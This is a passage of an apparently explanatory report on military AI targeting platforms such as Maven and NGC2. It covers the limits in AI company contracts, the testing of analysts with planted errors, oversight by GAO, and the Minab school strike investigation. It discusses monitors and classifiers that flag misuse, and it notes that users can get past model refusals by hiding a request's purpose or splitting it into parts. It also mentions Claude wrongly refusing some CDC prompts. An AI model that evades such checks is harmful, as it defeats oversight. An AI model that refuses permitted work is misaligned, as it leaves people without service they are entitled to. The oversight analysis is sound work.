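The weapons clause adds little to existing policy. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing but refers to "Department policy" with no date in the sentence on human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post based on readers' research into national security law, argues that the existing rules have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of those rules at any time.

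The surveillance clause, which OpenAI added on 2 March, is firmer. It addresses the purchase of commercial data, the example Amodei had given. If Axios' source was right, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI that it had refused Anthropic three days earlier. The terms were published before Michael confirmed that Maven had ChatGPT, so the current contract may differ.

Google and SpaceX do not appear to have published their contracts. By February, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had agreed to let the military use their tools in any lawful scenario, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth's January order makes it likely that their classified agreements allow the same uses, but it is not known whether those agreements contain further limits.

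### What each kind of limit can detect

Suppose an officer switches off Maven's approval point, so that the platform sends targets straight to a missile battery. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in such a fully automated chain. Claude might still receive the same prompt as before, such as a request to list the vehicles that match a launcher's description. The five ways of enforcing a limit differ in whether anyone would notice the change.

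| Method | What it can detect | Would it catch the missing approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Nothing by itself | Only if somebody told the company |
| Model refusals | A forbidden purpose that is plain from the prompt | Probably not, because the prompt is unchanged |
| Company staff on site | Whatever the military lets them see | Only if they could inspect Maven's settings |
| Company control of deployment | Suspicious requests, if the company can read the alerts | Probably not, because the setting is in Maven |
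| Government policy alone | Anything in the military's logs | Yes, if someone independent checks them |

Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov depended on the contract. The company had to rely on the Pentagon and its contractors to learn how they used the model, and asking could cause trouble. Michael's case for the designation included a complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

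Refusals work even where the company has no access, because they are trained into the model. But a user can hide the purpose of a request or split it into parts that look harmless. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Staff on site can ask questions that nobody built into a filter, but they cannot read everything. At Maven's wartime peak, its models handled about 20 billion tokens a day, or very roughly 15 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so reading it all would take about 125,000 people. Staff would have to work from samples and automatic alerts.

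OpenAI's approach gives the company the most technical control. OpenAI says it can verify that the military respects its limits by running and updating classifiers that flag suspicious requests. This should work better for surveillance than for weapons, because a request to match thousands of Americans' names with their locations looks suspicious in itself. OpenAI also argues that a model in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on the device. That is reasonable for a drone that loses its link, but much less convincing for a command platform, which can send orders to a weapon over a network.

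Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff that the government cited in court. OpenAI criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, and both criticisms have some force. A contract with no way to detect violations depends on trust, and a classifier that checks only prompts can miss how the military uses the answers.

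Only the government could see the whole process, from the prompt to the strike. But limits on use are meant to restrain the government itself, so policy is weak unless an inspector general or a congressional committee can examine the logs.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or cut a budget, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael told CBS News. A second, practical argument is that a headquarters using models from several companies could hardly follow different rules for each one during a battle.

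Michael also said that law and policy already bar the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. He is wrong about weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. On surveillance, the government can legally buy Americans' data, which supports Amodei's view that the law lags behind what AI can do with that data.

A company's veto over military use could be dangerous in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a limit. A base with 20 drones approaching would not have time to make that call. However, Anthropic had no way to block a request to Claude Gov, so a commander could have gone ahead and argued about the contract later. The danger is greater when a company's safeguards can stop a request,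 as OpenAI's may be able to. The Pentagon should find out what those safeguards block before it relies on the model in a crisis.

Companies have a strong case for refusing uses their products are unfit for. A manufacturer can say that its bridge won't carry a tank without interfering in military command. Anthropic's limit on weapons was largely a claim that its models were unfit for that use. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have tested that claim, then loosened the limit as the models improved. Anthropic's limit on surveillance was mainly a judgement about what the law should forbid, and Congress has a better claim to decide that than either Anthropic or the Pentagon.

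Until Congress does so, a company should be free to decline the work, as Google did when it left Project Maven in 2018, and the Pentagon is free to buy from someone else. Punishing a company for its public criticism is much harder to defend, and would discourage other suppliers from reporting weaknesses in their own models.

But one company's refusal gives the public little lasting protection. Within months, Maven was running on models from companies that had accepted "all lawful purposes" terms or something close to them. A legal limit would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought, and would still apply if a chief executive changed their mind.

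Enforcing such a law would require someone with access to the right records. Claude Gov already included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, although Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. An inspector general with the necessary clearance could review scores like these alongside the log of changes to Maven's approval settings. This independent review might catch both kinds of misuse without letting a company interrupt an operation.

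## Testing and monitoring the platform

An inspector can read a platform's logs to check whether people followed the rules. But a military has to test the platform and its users together before a war, and keep checking them afterwards, to learn how often they make mistakes. The hardest decision is what to test, because a wrongful strike can result from a series of steps that each work well on their own.

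### Why testing each part is not enough

Laboratories usually test one component at a time. The US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications equipment, is testing software that recognises targets in drone video, for example. Its engineers train the software on images from varied environments and have tried it with an operational unit. They also plan a live flight test in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. Such tests can show whether the software spots a camouflaged launcher, but not whether an analyst at headquarters will notice when it mistakes a harvester for a launcher.

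Small error rates also add up. Suppose the case against the truck in the warehouse depends on four outputs: the detector's label, the estimated position, the translation of an intercepted message, and the software's match between that message and the truck. If each is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, all four will be right only 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Reviewers should catch many mistakes, but they can also add their own, for example by clicking the wrong one of two neighbouring icons. Testing the four components separately would not measure either effect.

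Tests should therefore cover the people who will do the work, the data they will have, the models and the procedures together, at the pace the commander expects in war. A reviewer who can find an outdated photograph in ten minutes may miss it if given only 80 seconds. The team can also do better than the component scores suggest, because a mediocre detector may be safe if analysts know its weaknesses and have time to check its output.

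### Laboratory, exercise and war

Claims about a platform's performance can come from three settings, and a buyer should always ask which one.

Laboratory accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on a fixed set of examples. It is easy to measure and useful for comparing two versions of a model. But the examples may differ greatly from the conditions in which the force will fight, and people in the laboratory don't work under the fatigue and danger of combat.

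An exercise adds people, time pressure and an opposing force. The organisers also know where every vehicle is, so they can check every identification, which they could not do in a war. They lose this advantage if they record only how fast the staff worked. An exercise is a weaker test of how well civilians are protected, because few are present and everyone knows that a mistake will not kill anyone.

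A platform's results in war matter most and are the hardest to measure. Analysts can often see that a weapon destroyed a building without knowing who was inside. They may never learn about launchers that the software missed. Investigators would have to examine at least a random sample of the strikes to estimate the number of mistakes among the 13,000 targets hit in Iran. They would also need evidence from outside the targeting system, because a military may record civilians it kills as fighters, as +972 alleged Israel did.

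### From permitted uses to release

#### Defining the use and testing on local data

The claim "the platform supports targeting" is too broad to test. A testable description might allow analysts to search daylight drone video of one region for rocket launchers, and to nominate a launcher as a target only after confirming it with a second source. It should also list forbidden uses, such as sending the detector's alerts straight to a weapon. The military should set the pass mark at this stage, because after months of work there will be pressure to accept whatever score the platform gets.

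The next step is to test the software on data from the place where the force will use it. For the farming district, testers could record a week of drone video and use ground observers or a second sensor to establish what each vehicle was. The supplier must not train the software on this video, or the score will partly reflect memorized footage. The test should include harvesters, school buses and ambulances in realistic numbers, and testers should report the errors for each type, since a detector can have a good average score and still regularly mistake ambulances for military trucks.

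#### Planting errors in the records

Testers can plant known mistakes in a copy of the platform's records and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. On a command platform, testers might label a harvester as a launcher, put a recent date on an old photograph, remove a school from the no-strike list or copy one report into three databases.

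The staff should know that such tests happen but not when. Planted errors should be fairly rare, because people who find one every few minutes will probably look harder than usual. The test copy must have no connection that could carry an order to a real weapon. Testers also need to count how many valid targets the staff reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

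Reviewers can get a perfect score on a test and still miss a substantial share of errors. For example, reviewers who miss 10 percent of errors on average would have about a 4 percent chance of catching all 30 errors planted in a test (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). By the rule of three, when reviewers miss none of *n* planted errors, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*.

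| Planted errors, all caught | True miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One miss in the 30 would raise the first figure to about 15 percent. Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 nominations a day and 20 of them contain a serious mistake. At a 10 percent miss rate, about two of those mistakes would get through every day.

The rule assumes that the planted errors are independent and resemble real ones. Thirty copies of the same mislabelled harvester are little more than one test. If the 30 errors are ten each of three kinds, the miss rate for any one kind could be as high as 26 percent. The test should therefore cover different kinds of error, and some errors should appear late in a long shift.

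Testers should give the same cases to a second group using the older procedures. Without that comparison, a legislator might reject a platform for missing 5 percent of errors when the staff it replaces miss 10 percent. A legislator might also approve a platform that is much faster than the older procedures without anyone noticing that it is less accurate.

#### The legal review

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which has not ratified the protocol, has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets. A military can avoid that argument by reviewing any platform that influences targeting decisions.

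Lawyers reviewing an artillery shell consider whether a crew can aim it at a specific target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For a platform, they need to judge whether staff who use it as planned can still tell civilians from fighters, weigh the expected harm and take precautions. They need test results to judge this. A lawyer who knows only that a detector finds 95 percent of military objects cannot tell whether a third of its alerts will be right or nearly all of them. The review should therefore follow the tests, though a lawyer should help design them. The review doesn't replace legal advice on each strike.

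#### Approving the release

The official who approves the release should not report to the manager whose programme depends on it. The approval should name the version, the region and the permitted uses, and it should expire on a set date. Permission to run on a military network is not enough, because it concerns security, and a secure platform can still misidentify a harvester as a launcher.

### Monitoring and retesting

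A platform can get worse without any change to its software. For example, large machines fill a farming district's roads when the harvest begins, and the detector raises more false alerts. GAO noted in 2022 that a military must continuously monitor fielded AI in case new data harms its performance, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*.

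Useful measures include the number of alerts, the age of the evidence, the time reviewers spend and the share of nominations they refuse. None of these can be interpreted alone. For example, if refusals fall from two-thirds of alerts to one-third, conditions may have become easier for the detector, or reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. To find out which, a separate team can re-examine a random sample of approved nominations. If it checks 300 and finds no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 percent for the error rate, provided the team has good enough evidence to recognise a mistake.

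Someone also needs the authority to switch off a function when its results fall below the pass mark, as soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps could during Maven's development.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September. The instruction requires Pentagon organisations to check that an AI capability meets its performance benchmarks before they deploy it, and to monitor those benchmarks while it is in use. A person must also approve any change that AI makes to code on which safety or security depends. The instruction's value will depend on the benchmarks, and a programme could choose ones that measure only the software. A buyer should therefore add one for the share of errors that human reviewers catch.

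Software updates need new tests even when they improve the software. For example, analysts may have learned that their detector confuses launchers with harvesters. An update fixes that fault but sometimes confuses launchers with timber lorries. The detector's average accuracy is higher, but the team may catch fewer of its mistakes because the analysts are still checking for harvesters. A laboratory test would measure the gain in accuracy but not the mistakes that analysts fail to catch.

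It would be impractical to repeat every test after every update. If each of NGC2's 40 or so applications changed once a month, the Army would receive about two updates every working day. A sensible rule would match the test to the change:

- A change to a spare-parts list needs only automatic checks.
- A new model, prompt, detection threshold, ranking weight or approval screen needs a new round of planted errors.
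- A new region, a new type of target or a direct link to a weapon needs a new legal review as well.

Testers should run the same set of cases on each version so they can compare results, and add new cases each time so that a supplier cannot tune the software to pass a familiar test.

### What the NGC2 trials measured

The Army has tested NGC2 in exercises since September 2025. The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions used the prototype in Ivy Sting, Ivy Mass and Lightning Surge. The prototype phase ended in July 2026 with Project Convergence-Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California. Terrill reported that this ten-day event involved about 10,000 people from US and allied forces and industry, along with 90 technologies.

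On 29 July the U.S. Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale". In its announcement, *Army leaders*, General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, said the exercise was testing "decision speed at the operational level, at scale". The Army also said NGC2 had shortened the steps from finding a target to striking it and let soldiers deal with more targets in less time, but it gave no figures for either gain. The announcement also didn't include the share of targets that soldiers misidentified or the share of the software's mistakes that they caught.

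Capstone 6 was a demanding test in other ways, because it strained a whole division's equipment in desert heat while an opposing force tried to disrupt it. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "functional but not optimized", which is believable given that some soldiers lost access to parts of it. The published results are reasonable evidence that NGC2 can work at the scale of a division, but they do not show that its users choose targets more accurately, because a headquarters can become faster by checking less.

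The Army could plant errors in an exercise as it introduces NGC2 at I Corps headquarters. At 30 a day, a ten-day exercise could include 300, enough to show a miss rate below about 1 percent if the staff caught them all. This would add little delay, because the Army was going to hold the exercise anyway. Delay matters if soldiers have to keep using worse equipment, and Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, argues that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough".

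With Capstone 6, the Army also began what it calls continuous delivery, in which units receive new capabilities as these become ready. The version soldiers use will therefore soon differ from the one they tested in July, so the rules for retesting matter more than any single trial.

### The October 2026 GAO review

*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit office, examines how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon's digital office, now the Super Intelligence Office, sets the policy, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February but thought the true number was probably higher.

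GAO asked ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey took place between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, and its main results were:

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
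| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three "don't know" |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |

Testing is meant to find risks, so the six projects with known risks are not necessarily the worst. The four that had found none deserve at least as much attention, though some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The three "don't know" answers are more troubling, because a team that plans to monitor a system has to build in the means to do it. The Pentagon's September instruction may since have settled the question for those teams.

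The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Two of the difficulties officials described would directly affect a command platform such as Maven, which runs on classified networks and uses language models from commercial suppliers. The Marine Corps said the tools for checking Responsible AI were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms, as Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported.

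GAO cautions that its sample of ten projects cannot represent the whole department, but its findings about staffing do not depend on that sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon still had 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan to finish in April. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at four organisations told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with.

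GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the division's staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed with both. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. KJZZ reported that the Pentagon had made neither change by 22 October.

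In January, Hegseth had argued for speed, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That might justify accepting an imperfect system in an emergency, but it doesn't explain why the seven posts are empty, because hiring people to share test methods would probably help the services field AI sooner.

### Cuts to the independent testers

The digital office also runs the Maven Smart System programme, so it has an interest in the platform's success. This makes a separate tester important. The Pentagon's separate tester is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress.

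In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staffing had risen to 45 posts by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which covers a GAO report from June. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even with the shorter list, there were nearly four programmes for each civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts.

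Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. GAO described a risk that faulty systems would reach troops but did not identify a case where this had happened. However, the office's staff told GAO that the armed services could use rapid prototyping to avoid legally required tests. NGC2 began as a prototype, so a legislator should ask whether it and Maven are on the list and, if not, who tests them.

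Outsiders now have less chance to check because the testing office has removed its annual reports from public view. The law requires the office to publish them online, but readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of US weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in August that publication helps make sure the Pentagon fixes serious faults (Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)). The official's concern is reasonable, since AI is good at combining scattered details. That concern justifies withholding those details, but the office could still publish whether each system passed and what kinds of test it faced.

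### Records for reconstructing a decision

An auditor who wants to know why a headquarters approved a strike on the warehouse has to recover what each person knew at the time. The current map will not show this, because users and software may have changed it since.

| What the auditor needs to establish | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | A copy of the screen at the moment of approval, with the items the reviewer opened and the time spent on each |
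| Where the evidence came from | The original image, message or report, with its source and date |
| What the software did | The version, model, settings, prompt and complete output |
| Who changed the data | Every edit and override, with the value it replaced |
| Who had the power to approve | The permissions and approval settings in force, and who had set them |
| Why the person approved or refused | A name, a time, a reason and any objection from a colleague |
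| What reached the weapon | The order, the time of receipt and any attempt to cancel it |

The platform has to save the language model's original answers, because investigators who run the same prompt again may get a different one. Clocks across the system also have to agree. If a drone's clock runs two minutes ahead of the one at headquarters, the log may show the drone's warning after a strike even though the warning came first.

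The September instruction covers part of this. Harper reported that it requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Such records would help fill the traceability gap that Lugo and Davis found in the Pentagon's acquisition rules. But the records would cover only how a team built and tested the software, and an auditor also needs to know what a particular reviewer did with it.

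A military should keep records of the target nominations that reviewers refuse as well as those they approve. Without records of refusals, nobody can learn from the mistakes reviewers caught or calculate how often they disagree with the software. The records should be stored where neither the unit nor the supplier can alter them, and few people should have access, because an enemy could use a complete log to learn how the force finds its targets.

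The best way to check the records is to use them before anything goes wrong. Each month an auditor could pick one approved and one refused nomination at random and ask an uninvolved officer to reconstruct both decisions from the records within a day, without help from the original staff or the supplier. If the officer cannot tell, for example, how old the photograph was when the reviewer approved the strike, the programme's engineers know that the system needs to record it.

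## Investigating a wrongful strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, and US targeting data still listed it as military.

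The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. The fullest account of the inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Like the testimony about Lavender, it relies on anonymous officials. They were directly involved in the inquiry, so they are good witnesses to what it found, but they also chose what to reveal. People outside the government can check the officials' description of the building against satellite images, but not yet their account of decisions inside Central Command, which carried out the strike.

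### From an old record to a missile

A wall and a separate entrance divided the school from the base in 2016, about ten years before the strike, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report on the first military inquiry. The Los Angeles Times reported that commercial satellite images show the work complete by 2017. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the site's conversion slightly earlier, more than a decade ago. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from the town, but the law protects them equally.

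The site's new use as a school was easy to see. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school also had a website with photographs of its pupils.

The military's main record did not change. According to ARY News' summary, the outdated data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to US forces. Bloomberg discovered in June that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The wording of the remarks is not public, so the analyst may have recorded new walls without concluding that the building was a school.

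In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault on Iran. Pentagon staff had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. The officials told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalise the targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

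Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare such a list, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The published account does not establish whether the software ranked the site highly or people chose it while using the software. An investigator would need to know which happened, because the two errors need different remedies.

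The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams might have questioned the target. They map where civilians are, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Biden administration expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth then cut several of the teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Review by these teams was not compulsory but had become routine. According to the officials, nobody from the team reviewed the Minab target, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning.

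The attack on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives two later times from Iranian sources. A resident who had spoken to four people with direct knowledge said that at around 10 a.m. staff began calling parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45 a.m. If both are right, the staff had about 45 minutes to empty the building.

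The missiles probably went where planners had sent them. NPR (2026) found from satellite images that about half a dozen other buildings in the compound had been hit, and Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in such images, described "very precise targeting". A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners have chosen, so no pilot was above the school who might have noticed children in the yard. The last realistic chance to recognise the mistake therefore came when someone was looking at the target on a screen or in a file.

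Counts of the dead still differ. The Minab prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Of the pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports describe a girls' school. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

### What the inquiries have concluded

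The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its report on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof needed for a criminal conviction. The report is not binding, as the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* noted, though a court could later draw on its evidence.

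The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself and rejected the possibility that they had hit it by accident while attacking the base, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. Aiming at the building does not mean they knew it was a school, and the mission based its case on recklessness. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reported its finding that the United States had been aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had gone ahead without adequate checks. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

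Bloomberg's sources emphasised the outdated classification, but according to Reuters' summary, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. Both accounts could be true, because the old record might have made the building seem a plausible place for a commander, and a new tip might have made that record look current.

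The mission and the Pentagon's investigators agree that someone should have checked the site more carefully, but they differ over how serious the failure was. The officials described an accumulation of small, preventable mistakes, while the mission said the failure "went beyond negligence". Which description fits depends on what particular people knew on the day. Recklessness is a fair description if a commander knew that much of the target data was old and approved the list anyway, but it is harder to prove against any one person if everyone assumed that someone else had checked. The platform's audit records should help to settle this, if Central Command kept them.

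The US government has not engaged with the mission's evidence in public. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. After the report came out, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict (quoted in Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). The same UN report also accused Iran's authorities of crimes against humanity over their crackdown on protesters, but that does not bear on whether anyone verified the target in Minab.

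President Trump at first suggested Iran was responsible. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Yet Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the missiles were American. Analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a weapon Iran does not have. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile. The government has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

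#### The unpublished report

The Pentagon's full investigation began in March and by September had been nearly complete for several months. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not be released before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. An official said at the time that the investigation was still under way.

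The elections were held on 3 November. The causes were still undisclosed on 22 November, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), in which the Russian news site 72news.ru summarised an article in The Atlantic. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

Congress has few other ways to find out. A memo of 3 March said that the Pentagon would not help congressional delegations visit Central Command's region without Hegseth's personal approval. The Pentagon refused base visits requested by Senators Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican.

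Both versions of the annual defence bill include language to force the report's release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, so it could keep one open indefinitely. Counting the days from the strike would be better, because the Pentagon could still ask for more time but would have to give Congress a reason.

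### The warning that some staff expected

The officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting the platform to warn them if the intelligence behind a target was out of date or inconsistent. It's not clear why they expected this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to believe things about such tools that the contract does not support.

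On the published evidence, Palantir is probably right about the contract. The company did not create the old classification, and a platform cannot detect that a record is wrong merely by importing it. But being right about the contract doesn't mean the design was good. An operator who believes the software checks for stale data will take the absence of a warning to mean the data is current. Designers can make this error of omission less likely. For example, the approval screen could show when an analyst last confirmed what the building was for. If nobody had done so since 2016, the screen could leave the field blank and require someone to fill it in.

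The date has to be that of the judgement behind the record. A record that staff loaded into Maven in February might show a February date even if the judgement was ten years old.

Palantir also had some opportunity to notice the misunderstanding. Several former senior US military officials now work for the company, including some with high-level clearances who keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. It is not publicly known whether any of them knew what the operators expected. A buyer should ask for training that states plainly what the platform does not check, and should test whether users have understood it.

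#### The checks that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir built a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. It looks for reasons to disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

This change is welcome, and it suggests that such a check was technically possible before the war. But the anonymous source gave no figures for how many bad records the function finds or misses, or how many good ones it wrongly questions. Its value also depends on which data it can search. A search of only the main intelligence database would have missed the analyst's 2019 note, but comparing the classification with recent satellite images or the school's own website might well have identified the problem.

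The new function could also strengthen the belief that caused trouble before. Operators now have a real reason to expect warnings, so they may look less carefully at a target that produces none. The military should measure the share of planted errors that the function misses and show operators that figure. The contract should then state who is responsible when the function misses an error, because Palantir can no longer say that its product does not look for deficiencies.

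### Which change could have stopped the strike

The officials' account includes bad data, haste, staff cuts and reliance on AI. Listing these factors together makes it hard to decide what to fix first. It helps to ask, for each factor, whether the missiles would still have been launched if only that factor had been different.

| Change | Why it might have stopped the strike | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
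| Correct the main database in 2019 | The site would not have entered Maven as a Guard facility | The note may not have identified a school, and a new tip could have put the site back on the list |
| Allow another week | Staff would have had time to look again | The record had survived for about ten years without anyone correcting it |
| Have a civilian harm team review the site | Its members look for civilians as their main job | A team of ten could not have studied 1,000 targets closely |
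| Add a warning about old records | The operator would have had a reason to check | If hundreds of targets carried the warning, staff might have ignored it |
| Prepare the list without Maven | More people would have handled the file | They would have used the same database |
| Require a recent image of every building | The painted walls and play markings were visible from space | A hurried analyst could still have missed them |

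Correcting the database is the earliest fix, and it would have protected the school in every later plan. But militaries keep records on a huge number of buildings, and some will always be wrong, so a good process also has to catch a bad record before anyone acts on it.

Requiring analysts to look at a recent image of each site is probably the change most likely to have prevented the strike. It doesn't depend on an analyst's note reaching the right system or on software detecting a contradiction. It is also feasible on a short timetable, since 20 analysts spending ten minutes on each site could check 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours. They would have to be asked what the building was currently used for, not just whether the coordinates matched the file.

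Haste is a better explanation for the failure to check the target than for the error in its file. The building had been a school for years during peacetime, when staff could have corrected the file. An extra week would have helped only if someone had spent part of it verifying the target.

The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge. Bloomberg's reporters said it was unclear whether a civilian harm review would have raised questions about the site. From the public evidence, it seems likely that one would have, since the team routinely mapped civilian buildings and this one was easy to identify. But that assumes the team would have reached Minab on the list. Restoring the nine lost posts would also have done little if commanders had still excluded the team from planning. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, gave the cuts more weight. In September he introduced a resolution to impeach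 Hegseth that linked the strike to the dismantling of civilian protection and the removal of the most senior military lawyers, DeCamp reported.

An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that the problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not the use of AI within it. It was responding to speculation that Claude, which Maven was then using, might have been to blame. No published evidence shows that a language model misidentified the school. Lawfare is right that the error came from a record kept by people and could have led to the same strike if targets had been selected on paper.

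The distinction between human error and software error is less clear once a platform runs most of the process. Maven let people prepare the target list in minutes, and some users thought it was checking things that it wasn't. That probably gave people fewer occasions to open the target's file. The software did not create the mistake, but the way people used it made the mistake harder to catch.

The reported tip about a commander is the biggest uncertainty in this analysis. If planners chose the school because they believed he was there, a warning about the building's age might have seemed unimportant. They would still have needed to verify both the tip and the building, and to estimate how many other people were inside. The Pentagon's report should show which intelligence put the site on the list for the first day.

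### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

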